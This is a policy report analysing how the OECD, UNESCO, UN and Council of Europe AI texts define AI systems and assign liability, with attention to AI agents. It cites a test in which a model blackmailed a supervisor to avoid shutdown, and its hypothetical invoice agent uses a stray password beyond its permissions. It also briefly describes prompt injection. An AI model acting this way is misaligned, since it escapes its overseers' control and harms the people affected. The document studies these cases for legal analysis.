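# Whether treating AI as a tool in international legal texts survives agentic systems

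## The four texts, AI agents, and what it means to treat AI as a tool

Since 2019, governments have agreed on several international texts about artificial intelligence (AI). These texts set out how people should build and use AI systems and who should be responsible when one causes harm. Most of them treat AI as an instrument of its makers and users, so they place every duty on people, companies and states, and none on the system. This report calls that approach the tool framing.

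AI agents have made it contentious to treat AI as a tool. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal, using software or other means, with little human direction. Agents sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. Lawyers and policy writers disagree about whether texts that focus on AI's makers and users still assign responsibility correctly. Anyone drafting or judging such a text needs to know what the existing ones commit their signatories to.

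### The four texts

The oldest of the four texts is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union (EU), had endorsed its principles by 2024. The second is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. The third is *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a resolution of the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The fourth is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule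 of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

| Text | Adopting body | Date | Binding? | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | OECD Council | 22 May 2019; revised November 2023 and May 2024 | No | Governments that adhere, and "AI actors" |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO General Conference | 23 November 2021 | No | Member states, with guidance for AI actors |
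| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | General Assembly, without a vote | 21 March 2024 | No | Member states; others by invitation |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Committee of Ministers | 17 May 2024; open for signature since 5 September 2024 | Yes, for its parties, once in force | Parties: states and the EU |

The OECD and UNESCO use the term "AI actor" for people and organisations that have a role in an AI system's life cycle (the stages from design to retirement), and never for the system itself.

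Three of the four texts are soft law, which is agreed but does not legally bind states. The OECD still describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that carries "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to implement it. Soft-law wording can also become part of binding law. The convention takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD's, so nearly the same definition will bind the treaty's parties.

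The convention has not yet entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dated to 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states.

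### How an AI agent works

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools to reach specific goals. It reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer, with minimal supervision. It is harder to trace who did what when several agents are involved, but the legal problem is the same in kind, so "AI agent" can cover both.

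Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. The model can do nothing else on its own, so engineers build a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model access to other programs and feeds the results back to it. An invented but ordinary example shows how this loop works.

Suppose an office manager at a shipping firm tells an AI agent that eleven invoices to Norwegian customers have bounced and must be delivered today. This instruction is the goal. The scaffold passes it to the model with a list of programs the model may call, such as the mail server, the customer register and the firm's shared files. The model generates a plan to read the error messages, correct the addresses and resend the invoices. For its first action, the model generates a command to open the mail log, and the scaffold runs it. The scaffold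 returns the log's text to the model as an observation. It shows that the addresses were correct, and that the Norwegian mail servers are rejecting the firm's messages because the firm's domain settings lack a record that proves the sender's identity. Correcting the addresses would not help, so the model generates a new plan to change the domain settings.

The agent needs a password for that, and it finds one in a colleague's notes when it searches the shared files. Nobody has told it whether it may use the password. If the model's next command logs in and edits the settings, the invoices go out, but a mistake in the edit would also take down the firm's booking site.

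Three parties made choices that affected how likely the agent was to use the password, though none of them chose to use it. The developer, whoever trains the model or builds the system, chose the training that affects how likely the model is to stop and ask when it finds a stray password. The operator, whoever deploys the agent and sets its permissions (the EU's AI Act uses the word "deployer"), gave it access to the shared files and decided whether a person must approve changes. In the example, the operator is the firm's IT department. The user, who gives the agent its instructions in a given case, chose the wording and the deadline. One person can hold two of these roles, as a freelancer does when she runs an agent on her own laptop. A role can also be split, as when one company trains the model and another builds the scaffold.

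### How much agents can now do

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task an agent can finish by working through this loop. Its staff pay skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, time them, and fit a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is one half. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year.

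Official summaries tend to lag behind what agents can do. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned, said that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gap between half an hour and 27 hours exists because "reliably" is a much higher bar than a 50% success rate. But the tests have also become outdated quickly. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give dependable measurements above 16 hours.

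METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs unattended, though a drafter can easily mistake it for the latter. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a supervisor has less time to step in than the figure suggests. The test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on messier work.

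METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who hands over one such task cannot tell from the average success rate which group it belongs to, and a failed run may be the one that does the damage.

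The pace also matters for the wording of texts that governments rarely revise. The OECD Recommendation provides for a review by the Council within five years of its last revision, so by 2029, and at least once a decade after that. A clause that fits only what agents could do in the year it was drafted will be out of date well before its next review.

### Three senses of "tool"

The word "tool" appears in none of the definitions. The OECD and the convention define an AI system as a "machine-based system", UNESCO's definition begins with "information-processing technologies", and the General Assembly resolution has "artificial intelligence systems" throughout with no technical definition at all. Anyone who maintains that these texts treat AI as a tool, whether to praise them or to complain, has to show it from the clauses that assign duties and purposes. (Engineers add a trap of their own.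 In their usage the tools are the browser, the mail server and whatever else the agent operates.)

The charge also bundles together three separate claims.

In its descriptive sense, the tool framing is the claim that AI systems have no objectives except those that people give them. A spreadsheet easily fits that description, but the invoice agent is arguable. Nobody gave it the goal of getting into the domain account, but one can reply that this goal merely served the one it was given, delivering invoices, much as a left turn serves the destination someone typed into a satnav. That reply is harder to make in other cases. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. This happened in a test scenario, but it is hard to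 describe staying switched on as a goal that a person had assigned. Experts already describe agents' relationship to goals differently. The OECD writes that agents "pursue" goals, while the Partnership on AI's staff write that agents can "set" them.

In the normative sense, treating AI as a tool means that only people, companies and states should answer for harm. This sense is the easiest to find in the texts. Clause 1.5 of the OECD Recommendation provides that "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", and no clause places a duty on the system itself.

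AI is also a tool in an instrumental sense, as a means to ends such as development or health. The full title of the General Assembly's resolution ends with the words "for sustainable development". The headline of the United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, reflects the same idea, since people steer what they use. This sense matters to drafters because governments that adopt a text partly to spread AI will weigh every new liability against that aim. The preamble to the OECD Recommendation accordingly calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate".

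Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. Many legal systems make a dog's keeper pay for a bite, even though dogs have aims of their own, so the normative sense survives without the descriptive one. The reverse occurs in common-law countries, where a claimant with a maritime claim can sue the ship itself, although a ship has no aims. A treaty that banned some kind of AI would abandon the instrumental sense while leaving every duty on states and companies.

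So evidence that agents form their own objectives does not by itself show that people should stop answering for what the agents do. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that it is unfair to hold someone accountable for what she could neither foresee nor prevent. Likewise, if defenders of the framing show that the invoice agent only ever carried out human goals, they still have not shown whether the developer, the IT department or the office manager should pay for the lost bookings.

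### Five questions to put to any text

Since the framing lies in the clauses, a reader can look for it in any text, old or new, with the same five questions.

1. *Where do the system's objectives come from?* The answer is usually in the definition. A definition that requires people to have set the objectives may leave out exactly the systems that drafters worry about most. The OECD's present phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", keeps such systems in but leaves open whose objectives they are.

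2. *Who bears the duties?* Developer, operator and user should each be checked against the text's own term. The OECD counts as AI actors those who play an active role in the life cycle, including whoever deploys or operates the system. Yet clause 1.5 lists "AI system users" separately, among the parties with whom AI actors should co-operate. On that reading the office manager who typed the instruction owes nothing. A treaty adds a layer, because its duties fall on states, which then have to pass them on to companies through domestic law.

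3. *At which stages do the duties apply?* The OECD's life cycle runs from planning and data collection through testing to operation, monitoring and retirement. An agent's steps all fall in the operating stage, when the developer may have no view of them, but the training that shaped those steps came much earlier. A duty that ends when the product goes on sale misses the password. A duty that begins only with use misses the training.

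4. *What happens with an act that nobody intended or foresaw?* Several legal devices compete here, and they give different results for the booking site that went down. Attribution is a rule that counts an act as the act of a given person, company or state, so the firm would answer as if its own staff had edited the settings. Under a fault rule a customer who lost money has to prove that someone was careless. Strict liability removes that burden, because it is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, judged by conduct and not by result, so a careful firm owes nothing even though the site was down all day. When no rule reaches anyone, although it seems that someone should answer, lawyers and philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. The Just Security authors see a risk of one between states, since an agent's actions are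 not directly attributable to a state and states usually answer only for foreseeable harm.

The OECD text only partly addresses the problem. Clause 1.2 covers "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", all of which are things a person does with a system. Clause 1.4 goes further, requiring that people be able to override, repair or decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". This provides for stopping an agent but leaves open who pays for what it did before anyone stopped it.

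5. *What remedy and what legal status follow?* A remedy may be money, a correction or an order to stop. Under clause 1.3 of the OECD Recommendation, AI actors should give people whom a system adversely affects enough information to challenge its output. That suits someone whose loan application a system turned down better than a customer facing a dead booking page. Legal status comes in because some writers would let the agent itself owe the remedy. For that it would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which companies have and which is worth little to a victim if the holder has no assets. And where the text is soft law, a claimant has to find a domestic statute or contract to sue on, whatever remedy the text describes.

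## Reading the definition: who sets the system's objectives

The first of the five questions is where a system's objectives come from. The OECD's definition of an AI system deserves the closest reading here because the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act both borrow from it. The OECD has revised that definition since 2019 and no longer describes the objectives as defined by people.

### Four versions side by side

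The OECD Council adopted its first definition in May 2019 and the current one in November 2023. The EU adapted the 2023 wording for Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024. The newest version comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in which 40 experts summarise the science for governments.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | UN panel, 2026 |
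|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as OECD 2023 | None |
| How the system works | Makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD 2023 | Systems "perceive, learn and act" and infer outputs from inputs |
| Outputs listed | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD 2023 | Adds actions |
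| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Same as OECD 2023 | None |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "varying degrees of autonomy" |
| Change after deployment | None | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Varying degrees of adaptiveness |

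Only the 2019 version mentions people. The 2023 version keeps the objectives but doesn't specify whose they are, and the 2026 version doesn't mention objectives. The UN panel does define an AI agent separately, as a computer system that can "plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals", but again doesn't specify whose goals.

The duties in a legal text apply only to what its definitions cover, so the 2019 wording covered a system only if its objectives were "human-defined". Suppose a country had copied that wording into a liability statute. A company whose agent had pursued an objective nobody assigned could have argued that no human had defined it, so the agent was not an "AI system" and the statute did not apply. A court would probably have answered that the agent also had a human-defined objective, and that one such objective was enough. Even so, the wording would have helped the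 victim very little, because it did not specify which human. In the invoice example, the office manager defined the objective, but she had less influence than the developer or the IT department over whether the agent used the password.

So the deletion widened the scope of the OECD's text. It also removed the words closest to the tool framing's descriptive claim that all of a system's objectives come from people.

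### Why the OECD changed the wording

The OECD gave its reasons in a post, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, and later clarified the new wording in an explanatory memorandum in March 2024 (OECD, 2024). According to the post, the edit on objectives reflects a scientific consensus that objectives may be explicit or implicit. They are explicit when a developer programs them directly into the system, and implicit when they follow from rules a person has specified or when the system can learn new objectives.

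The post gives two examples of implicit objectives. Engineers program a self-driving system to obey traffic rules, which serve to protect lives, though the system does not "know" that. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours answers like those they preferred.

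These examples differ in a way that matters for responsibility. The car's program doesn't state its objective, but the engineers know it because they know what traffic rules are for. The language model's developer chooses the text and the feedback, but nobody writes down the resulting objectives, and the developer may not know exactly what they are. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* adds a more indirect case, Constitutional AI, in which other AI models guide a model's training according to principles that people have written. Aspen Digital conjectures that such principles are more abstract than objectives, and it reads "explicit or implicit" as covering this arrangement too.

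"Implicit" therefore covers both objectives that a person holds but did not program and objectives that emerged from training and perhaps no person holds. This breadth is harmless if the word is used only to determine which systems the text covers. It becomes a problem if a later clause relies on the word, for example by making an operator responsible for whatever the agent does "in pursuit of its objectives". The parties would then argue about whether getting into the domain account was one of the invoice agent's objectives, and they could not use the definition to settle the dispute.

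Most of the other edits are less contentious. The OECD added "infers" to stress the role of input, which may come from people or machines. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. "Adaptiveness" describes systems that keep changing after deployment, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

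The OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" because it worried that people might read the phrase as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time, when it meant that different systems have different levels. That explains why it rearranged the sentence but not why it removed "designed", since "different AI systems are designed to operate with different levels" would have prevented the misreading. The reading that the OECD wanted to rule out now describes agents rather well, since the IT department can require approval for every change in the morning and switch the requirement off in the afternoon.

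Member countries also pursued the update urgently, before a full report on how governments were implementing the Recommendation, partly because they wanted the definition to align with rules the EU and Japan were preparing. None of the reasons in the post concerns who should be responsible for harm.

### Applying the definition to an agent

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an AI agent satisfies every element of the EU definition of an AI system, and the OECD's version differs too little to change the result. A company that deploys an agent therefore cannot avoid either text by arguing that the agent is not an AI system. It is less certain that the definition describes agents well enough for the duties that depend on it.

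The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026), by staff members Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, compares published definitions of agents with the elements of the OECD's own definition. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, all 18 sources in the comparison included objectives and outputs, but only four included data or other input. Despite the agreement on some elements, CNIL, the French data protection authority, still found no universally accepted definition of an agent in its *Agentic AI* (August 2026).

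Influence on environments is the element that fits agents best. Nannini and colleagues regard it as what separates agents from models that only produce text, because an agent can send emails, move money or edit a firm's domain settings.

Autonomy fits too, and the OECD paper makes it more precise than the Recommendation does. PPC Land reports four levels:

- The system recommends, and only a person decides whether to act.
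- The system suggests an action and carries it out if a person approves.
- The system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.
- The system acts with no human involvement.

If the firm's IT department has to approve every change, the invoice agent is on the second level, and someone there sees the password step before it happens. On the third level, the safeguard works only if that person can act faster than the agent. An agent may take only a few seconds to log in and edit a setting, so the third level can easily turn into the fourth.

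Organisations often set autonomy separately for each kind of action, so a single agent can have several levels of autonomy at once. The evidence comes from interviews with 25 organisations for the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026). None of them had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy, according to a Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). They typically limited the scope of the work and required human approval for actions that cannot be undone, such as payments or deleting data. The sample is small and probably makes organisations look more careful than they are, because the researchers approached 74 organisations and those with the most careless practices had little reason to agree to an interview. Still, the interviews show that the phrase "different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy" leaves out much of how operators control agents.

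The OECD paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which even a thermostat has. Agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategically. The definition of an AI system mentions autonomy but not agency, so a drafter who relies on it can distinguish systems by how closely people supervise them, but not by whether they form their own goals.

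#### Sub-goals

Whether any such systems exist is disputed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) maintains that any software agent that sets its own goals does so under an overall goal that its developers determined in advance. Nannini and colleagues assign a system that modifies its own goals without outside control to "the domain of science fiction". Both statements are plausible about the overall goal, except that someone other than the developer often sets it. The developer of the invoice agent, for example, had never heard of the Norwegian customers.

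The word "objectives" could include sub-goals or leave them out. Here, a person set the goal of delivering the invoices, and the agent generated the sub-goal of getting into the domain account. The choice of reading doesn't affect whether the definition covers the agent, because the agent has at least one objective either way. It does matter for clauses about purpose, such as the one in the OECD Recommendation on uses "outside of intended purpose", because the firm was using the agent for its intended purpose when the agent took a step that nobody intended.

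An attacker can also supply an objective by hiding instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. This attack is called prompt injection, and the *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* summary lists it among the problems that organisations have yet to solve. The attacker is human, so an objective planted this way would count as "human-defined" under the 2019 wording, which is another reason to doubt that the phrase ever identified the right person.

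#### Actions as outputs

The OECD's list of outputs does not include actions, but this omission does not narrow the definition's scope. The list is open, because it begins with "such as", and the OECD's own paper treats agents' outputs as typically being actions. The UN panel has added actions to the list.

The older examples, though, rest on the assumption that a person can usually ignore a prediction or recommendation before it has any effect. When the invoice agent's model generates a command, the scaffold runs it, so the effect follows almost immediately. A duty to check outputs before anyone relies on them would protect a loan applicant whose file goes to a bank clerk. For an agent, the same duty has to mean that someone checks the command before the scaffold runs it, and a drafter who wants that should state it explicitly.

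The OECD's definition covers AI systems, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the explanatory memorandum defines an AI model separately. The model produces text, but the whole system, including the scaffold, changes the domain settings. Distinguishing the model from the system stops an operator from arguing that the AI only wrote some text and that ordinary software did the damage.

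#### Memory

Whether an agent shows "adaptiveness" depends on what counts as change. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that in a standard deployment the model's parameters stay the same while it runs. The "memory" that companies market is stored text that the scaffold feeds back into the model's input. They warn that a law that treats this as learning might require a new certification for a system that has not changed.

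They are right about the mechanism, but their conclusion does not follow. If the invoice agent stores the password in its notes, it may log in straight away next time, even though the model is the same. The firm's customers care about what the system does, whether or not the model has changed. For this reason, Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory as adaptiveness. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

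#### Several agents

The definition applies to one system at a time. This works when one firm runs five co-ordinated agents, because the OECD treats the group as a single agentic system and the firm operates all of it, but it works badly when the agents belong to different firms. If the shipping firm's agent negotiates a delivery date with a customer's agent and they agree on an absurd one, the result may match neither system's objectives. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* argues that such effects have to be assessed at the level of the whole arrangement in which the agents work. No version of the definition treats such an arrangement as a unit, so a text meant to cover interactions between agents needs a separate clause for them.

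### Whether the revisions write developers out

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the four versions retreat from human responsibility by distancing developers from the systems they build. He reads the 2019 text as referring to developers twice, once as defining the objectives and once as designing the system. The 2023 revision removed both references, which in his view turned autonomy from a design choice into an inherent property of systems. The UN panel then dropped the objectives and wrote that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this equates data, which companies select, with experience, which living beings have. He expects the omission to carry over into policy because governments use UN assessments as a reference.

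The trend in his comparison is not steady, because the EU took the OECD's 2023 wording but put "designed to operate" back in. He also thinks the panel's definition reflects the outlook of its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of AI systems acting in ways their designers did not anticipate. That is a weak explanation for the drift as a whole, because the OECD had deleted both phrases more than two and a half years earlier, for reasons it gave at the time.

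The main reply to Salvaggio is that a definition only determines which systems a text covers, while other clauses assign duties. This reply succeeds for the OECD Recommendation. As JD Supra's *AI Watch* shows, the Recommendation defines "AI actors" alongside "AI system", and clause 1.5 makes those actors accountable, so deleting "human-defined" released none of them from accountability. The reply is even stronger for the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model provider, the system provider and the deployer each have separate duties, and the system-level duties depend largely on whether the system is high-risk. A lawyer would look to those duties, rather than to the word "designed", to find out what the Act requires of a developer.

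The UN panel's report has no such clauses, so the reply does not work in the same way. But the panel has no power to impose duties. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so leaving developers out of its definition relieves nobody of a duty. Salvaggio himself quotes the panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm, which suggests that its members had not overlooked the people who make those decisions.

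Salvaggio's worry is justified when drafters copy the definition without the text around it, as they have done with the OECD's. How much damage this would do depends on whether the new text says who is responsible. A clause such as "operators shall limit what an agent can access" works with any of the four definitions. A clause such as "AI systems should be safe and accountable" names nobody, so a reader would look for the responsible person in the definition and, with the panel's wording, find no one. Restoring "designed to operate" would imply a designer but would not create a duty. It would be better to name the duty-holder in the clause itself.

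One advantage of a definition without objectives is that nobody can escape it by disputing whose objective the agent was pursuing. But the text then contains no standard for what the system was supposed to do, so a drafter who needs one, for instance to define a malfunction, has to supply it elsewhere.

### Whether "levels of autonomy" misses what makes an agent

Osmond and Jego have the opposite complaint, that official definitions give too much weight to the machine's apparent mind and too little to the engineering around it. They compared eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers and conclude that the frameworks regulate the wrong thing.

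Osmond and Jego's central argument is that chatbots and agents differ in structure, whereas the phrase "levels of autonomy" suggests that a chatbot gradually becomes an agent as people supervise it less. An ordinary chatbot produces an answer and stops, while an agent's scaffold keeps a loop of commands and results going. An older, smaller model is highly agentic if somebody has put it in a loop and allowed it to write to a database, but even the most advanced model has no agency if it can only return text. The definitions don't mention the loop or the permissions, which give a system the power to do harm.

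The point about permissions is convincing. If the invoice agent had had access only to the mail server, it could not have found the password or changed the domain settings, whatever model it ran on. The point is also useful to lawyers, because an investigator can check the records to see who granted which access and when.

Osmond and Jego's argument against levels of autonomy is weaker. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the action. An operator can require that step for every command, only for irreversible ones, or for none, so autonomy by their own description is a matter of degree. The OECD paper defines its four levels by this same step. A loop either exists or does not, but how much it can do unsupervised varies, and a good legal text would address both.

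Osmond and Jego also claim that an agent's permissions and system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, strictly limit what the agent does. Yet in the same paper they dismiss a proposal to have AI agents refuse actions that would violate a treaty, arguing that a model's own reasoning is not a structural constraint. The second position is sounder. Telling an agent not to use passwords it comes across makes it less likely to use one, but locking a file that contains a password prevents the agent from reading it there. A drafter should therefore not accept a system prompt as proof that the operator controlled the agent.

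They criticise the AI Act for relying on "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", because an agent generates its steps as it goes and the developer therefore cannot foresee them. This argument could backfire, because a court that accepted it would give developers an excellent defence. But developers can predict that an agent with access to shared files will sooner or later come across a password, even if they cannot predict the exact command.

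Osmond and Jego's proposed definition shows how hard it is to do better. Their agentic system pursues "defined goals" with "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", which again leaves out who defines the goals and sets the objectives. "Minimal" is also a matter of degree. They also require the system to be "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Taken literally, this excludes an agent that has broken through its guardrails, so the definition would stop applying just when it was needed. The 2019 OECD wording had the same flaw, because it also made an assumption about proper behaviour a condition for being covered.

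The reply that other clauses assign duties answers Osmond and Jego only in part. They object that the Act's separation of provider and deployer fails when a company takes a freely available model, builds a loop around it and lets it write to a customer database. But Nannini and colleagues treat the model and the agent as separate objects of regulation, and note that a system's deployer may also be its provider. The company in the example would be both provider and deployer.

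The Act's heavier duties for those roles depend largely on the field in which a system operates. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that processes invoices and triggers payments is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The shipping firm's agent could have access to the whole domain without the heavier duties applying. Osmond and Jego have found a real gap here, but it is in the clauses on duties, so a new definition of "AI system" would not close it.

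Lawmakers would also do better to amend the duties than the definition. Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU chose a technology-neutral definition so that it would not have to rewrite it whenever designs changed. A definition that named today's execution loop would lose that neutrality, whereas a duty to restrict and record an agent's access would still apply after a change of design. Their compliance advice to providers leads to a similar practical result. They say that the first task under EU law is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and that classifying its architecture matters less.

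Some drafters will still want stricter rules that apply only to agents, and they will need a threshold. The OECD has suggested that future work could sort agentic systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, and according to PPC Land its paper also mentions the level of access to tools. Access is the most promising criterion because someone can check it before anything goes wrong. The number of agents would be a poor threshold. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that co-ordinates several agents, and Osmond and Jego warn that rules based on such a definition would not cover a single agent with the same powers, such as the invoice agent.

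## Reading the UNESCO recommendation and the General Assembly resolutions: who answers for harm

A text's definition of AI determines which systems it covers, but who answers for the harm they do depends on the clauses that assign duties. UNESCO's clauses are more explicit than those of the OECD or the UN General Assembly. UNESCO's member states agreed that responsibility must always rest with people or organisations, never with the machine, but they did not settle which person or organisation pays. The General Assembly's main resolution on AI contains much less about responsibility because its purpose is to spread AI's benefits.

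### Whom UNESCO counts as an AI actor

In paragraph 2 of the recommendation, UNESCO describes the features of AI that matter ethically instead of giving a single definition, which would have to change with the technology. It describes AI systems as "information-processing technologies" that can learn and perform cognitive tasks, and that typically show aspects of "reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control".

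An AI agent fits this description. Planning appears on the list, and again among the methods that a system may use. The description also applies regardless of who set the system's objectives, so nobody can avoid the recommendation by arguing that an agent pursued its own goal. According to the same paragraph, AI systems perform some tasks that only living beings could do before, and in the long term they could challenge people's sense of their own agency. The recommendation therefore doesn't depend on the claim that an AI system has only the objectives people give it. If it treats AI as a tool, it does so through its rules on responsibility.

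Those rules apply to "AI actors", a term that UNESCO uses more broadly than the OECD does. It covers anyone involved in at least one stage of the AI life cycle, including end-users, whom the OECD lists separately. The office manager who told the agent to deliver eleven invoices is therefore an AI actor under the UNESCO recommendation. UNESCO's life cycle also includes trade and financing, and paragraph 69 names insurers, investors and lawyers among the AI actors whom states should consult. A bank that lent money to the model's developer could therefore qualify. Governments qualify too, since paragraph 4 addresses member states both as AI actors and as regulators.

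The recommendation's term "AI actors" is so broad that it covers almost everyone connected with an agent. The developer, the shipping firm, the office manager and the bank are all AI actors, so a court cannot use the term to decide which of them should pay.

### What "always" requires

Three paragraphs use the word "always" about responsibility:

- Paragraph 35 asks states to make it "always possible" to assign ethical and legal responsibility, at every stage of the life cycle, to a physical person or an existing legal entity.
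- Under paragraph 42, when a decision or action rests "in any way" on an AI system, ethical responsibility and liability for it should in the end always be "attributable to AI actors", according to their role in the life cycle.
- Under paragraph 68, states that draft regulations should take into account that ultimate responsibility "must always lie with natural or legal persons".

These paragraphs have a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, they only rule out holding the machine itself responsible. Any responsible party must be a person or an organisation, but some losses may still stay with the victim, as they do when lightning strikes a barn. On the strong reading, someone must answer for every harm that an AI system causes, which rules out a responsibility gap.

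Paragraph 68 on its own fits the weak reading. Paragraph 35 is harder to reconcile with it, because a state whose law left nobody responsible in some case would have failed to make attribution "always possible". Under paragraph 55, states should also ensure that harms caused through AI systems are "investigated and redressed", with no exception for harm that was nobody's fault. Together, these paragraphs are hard to read as a rule about machines only, so the strong reading is better.

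On the strong reading, due diligence alone is not enough, although UNESCO did not spell this out. Paragraphs 43 and 51 call for due diligence mechanisms, and due diligence is judged by conduct. Suppose the developer trained the model to ask before using a stray password and tested it for this, the IT department restricted the agent's access as carefully as any comparable firm would, and the office manager gave a sensible instruction. If the agent logs in anyway and takes down the booking site, all three have been diligent and none of them owes the customers anything. A state that takes the "always" in paragraph 42 seriously therefore needs another rule in addition to due diligence, such as strict liability for one of the three. A public compensation fund would redress the harm, as paragraph 55 recommends, but no AI actor would answer for it.

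A liability rule can also fail in practice because the injured person can't get the evidence needed to use it. A customer who has to prove which party was careless needs the agent's logs and perhaps the developer's test records. The recommendation deals with evidence better than with the choice of who pays. Under paragraph 43, AI systems should be designed so that investigators can audit and trace how they worked, and paragraph 37 treats transparency as necessary for liability rules to work.

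Drafters should also distinguish two meanings of "attribute". UNESCO uses the word for assigning responsibility to someone, while a legal rule of attribution treats an act as someone's own. The shipping firm can be responsible for failing to protect a password even if the law does not treat the agent's login as the firm's act. A statute that copied "attributable" from paragraph 42 without defining it would leave a court to guess which meaning was intended.

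### Three laws that could claim to follow paragraph 42

The phrase "corresponding to their role" is the closest the UNESCO recommendation comes to a rule for dividing liability. It leaves much open, as in a hypothetical case where an AI agent's edit prevents a freight customer from booking for a day and the customer loses 30,000 euros. In this case, three countries have each passed a law to implement the recommendation.

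| Country | Rule | What happens | Customer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The operator pays without proof of fault and may then claim against the developer | The shipping firm pays | €30,000 |
| B | Each party pays only the share that matches its contribution | The court sets 60% for the firm and 40% for a foreign developer, which ignores the judgment | €18,000 |
| C | The customer must prove who was careless | The customer cannot get the developer's records or show that the firm was careless | Nothing |

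Countries A and B can both say that liability follows the parties' roles. Country C's government would argue that its law makes attribution possible whenever the evidence exists, but would struggle to reconcile the result with paragraph 55's call for redress. Paragraph 54 mentions redress across borders, which the customer in country B needs, but provides no way to obtain it.

A drafter who borrows paragraph 42 should therefore also specify who pays first, whether each party owes the whole sum or only a share, and who bears the loss if one of them cannot or will not pay.

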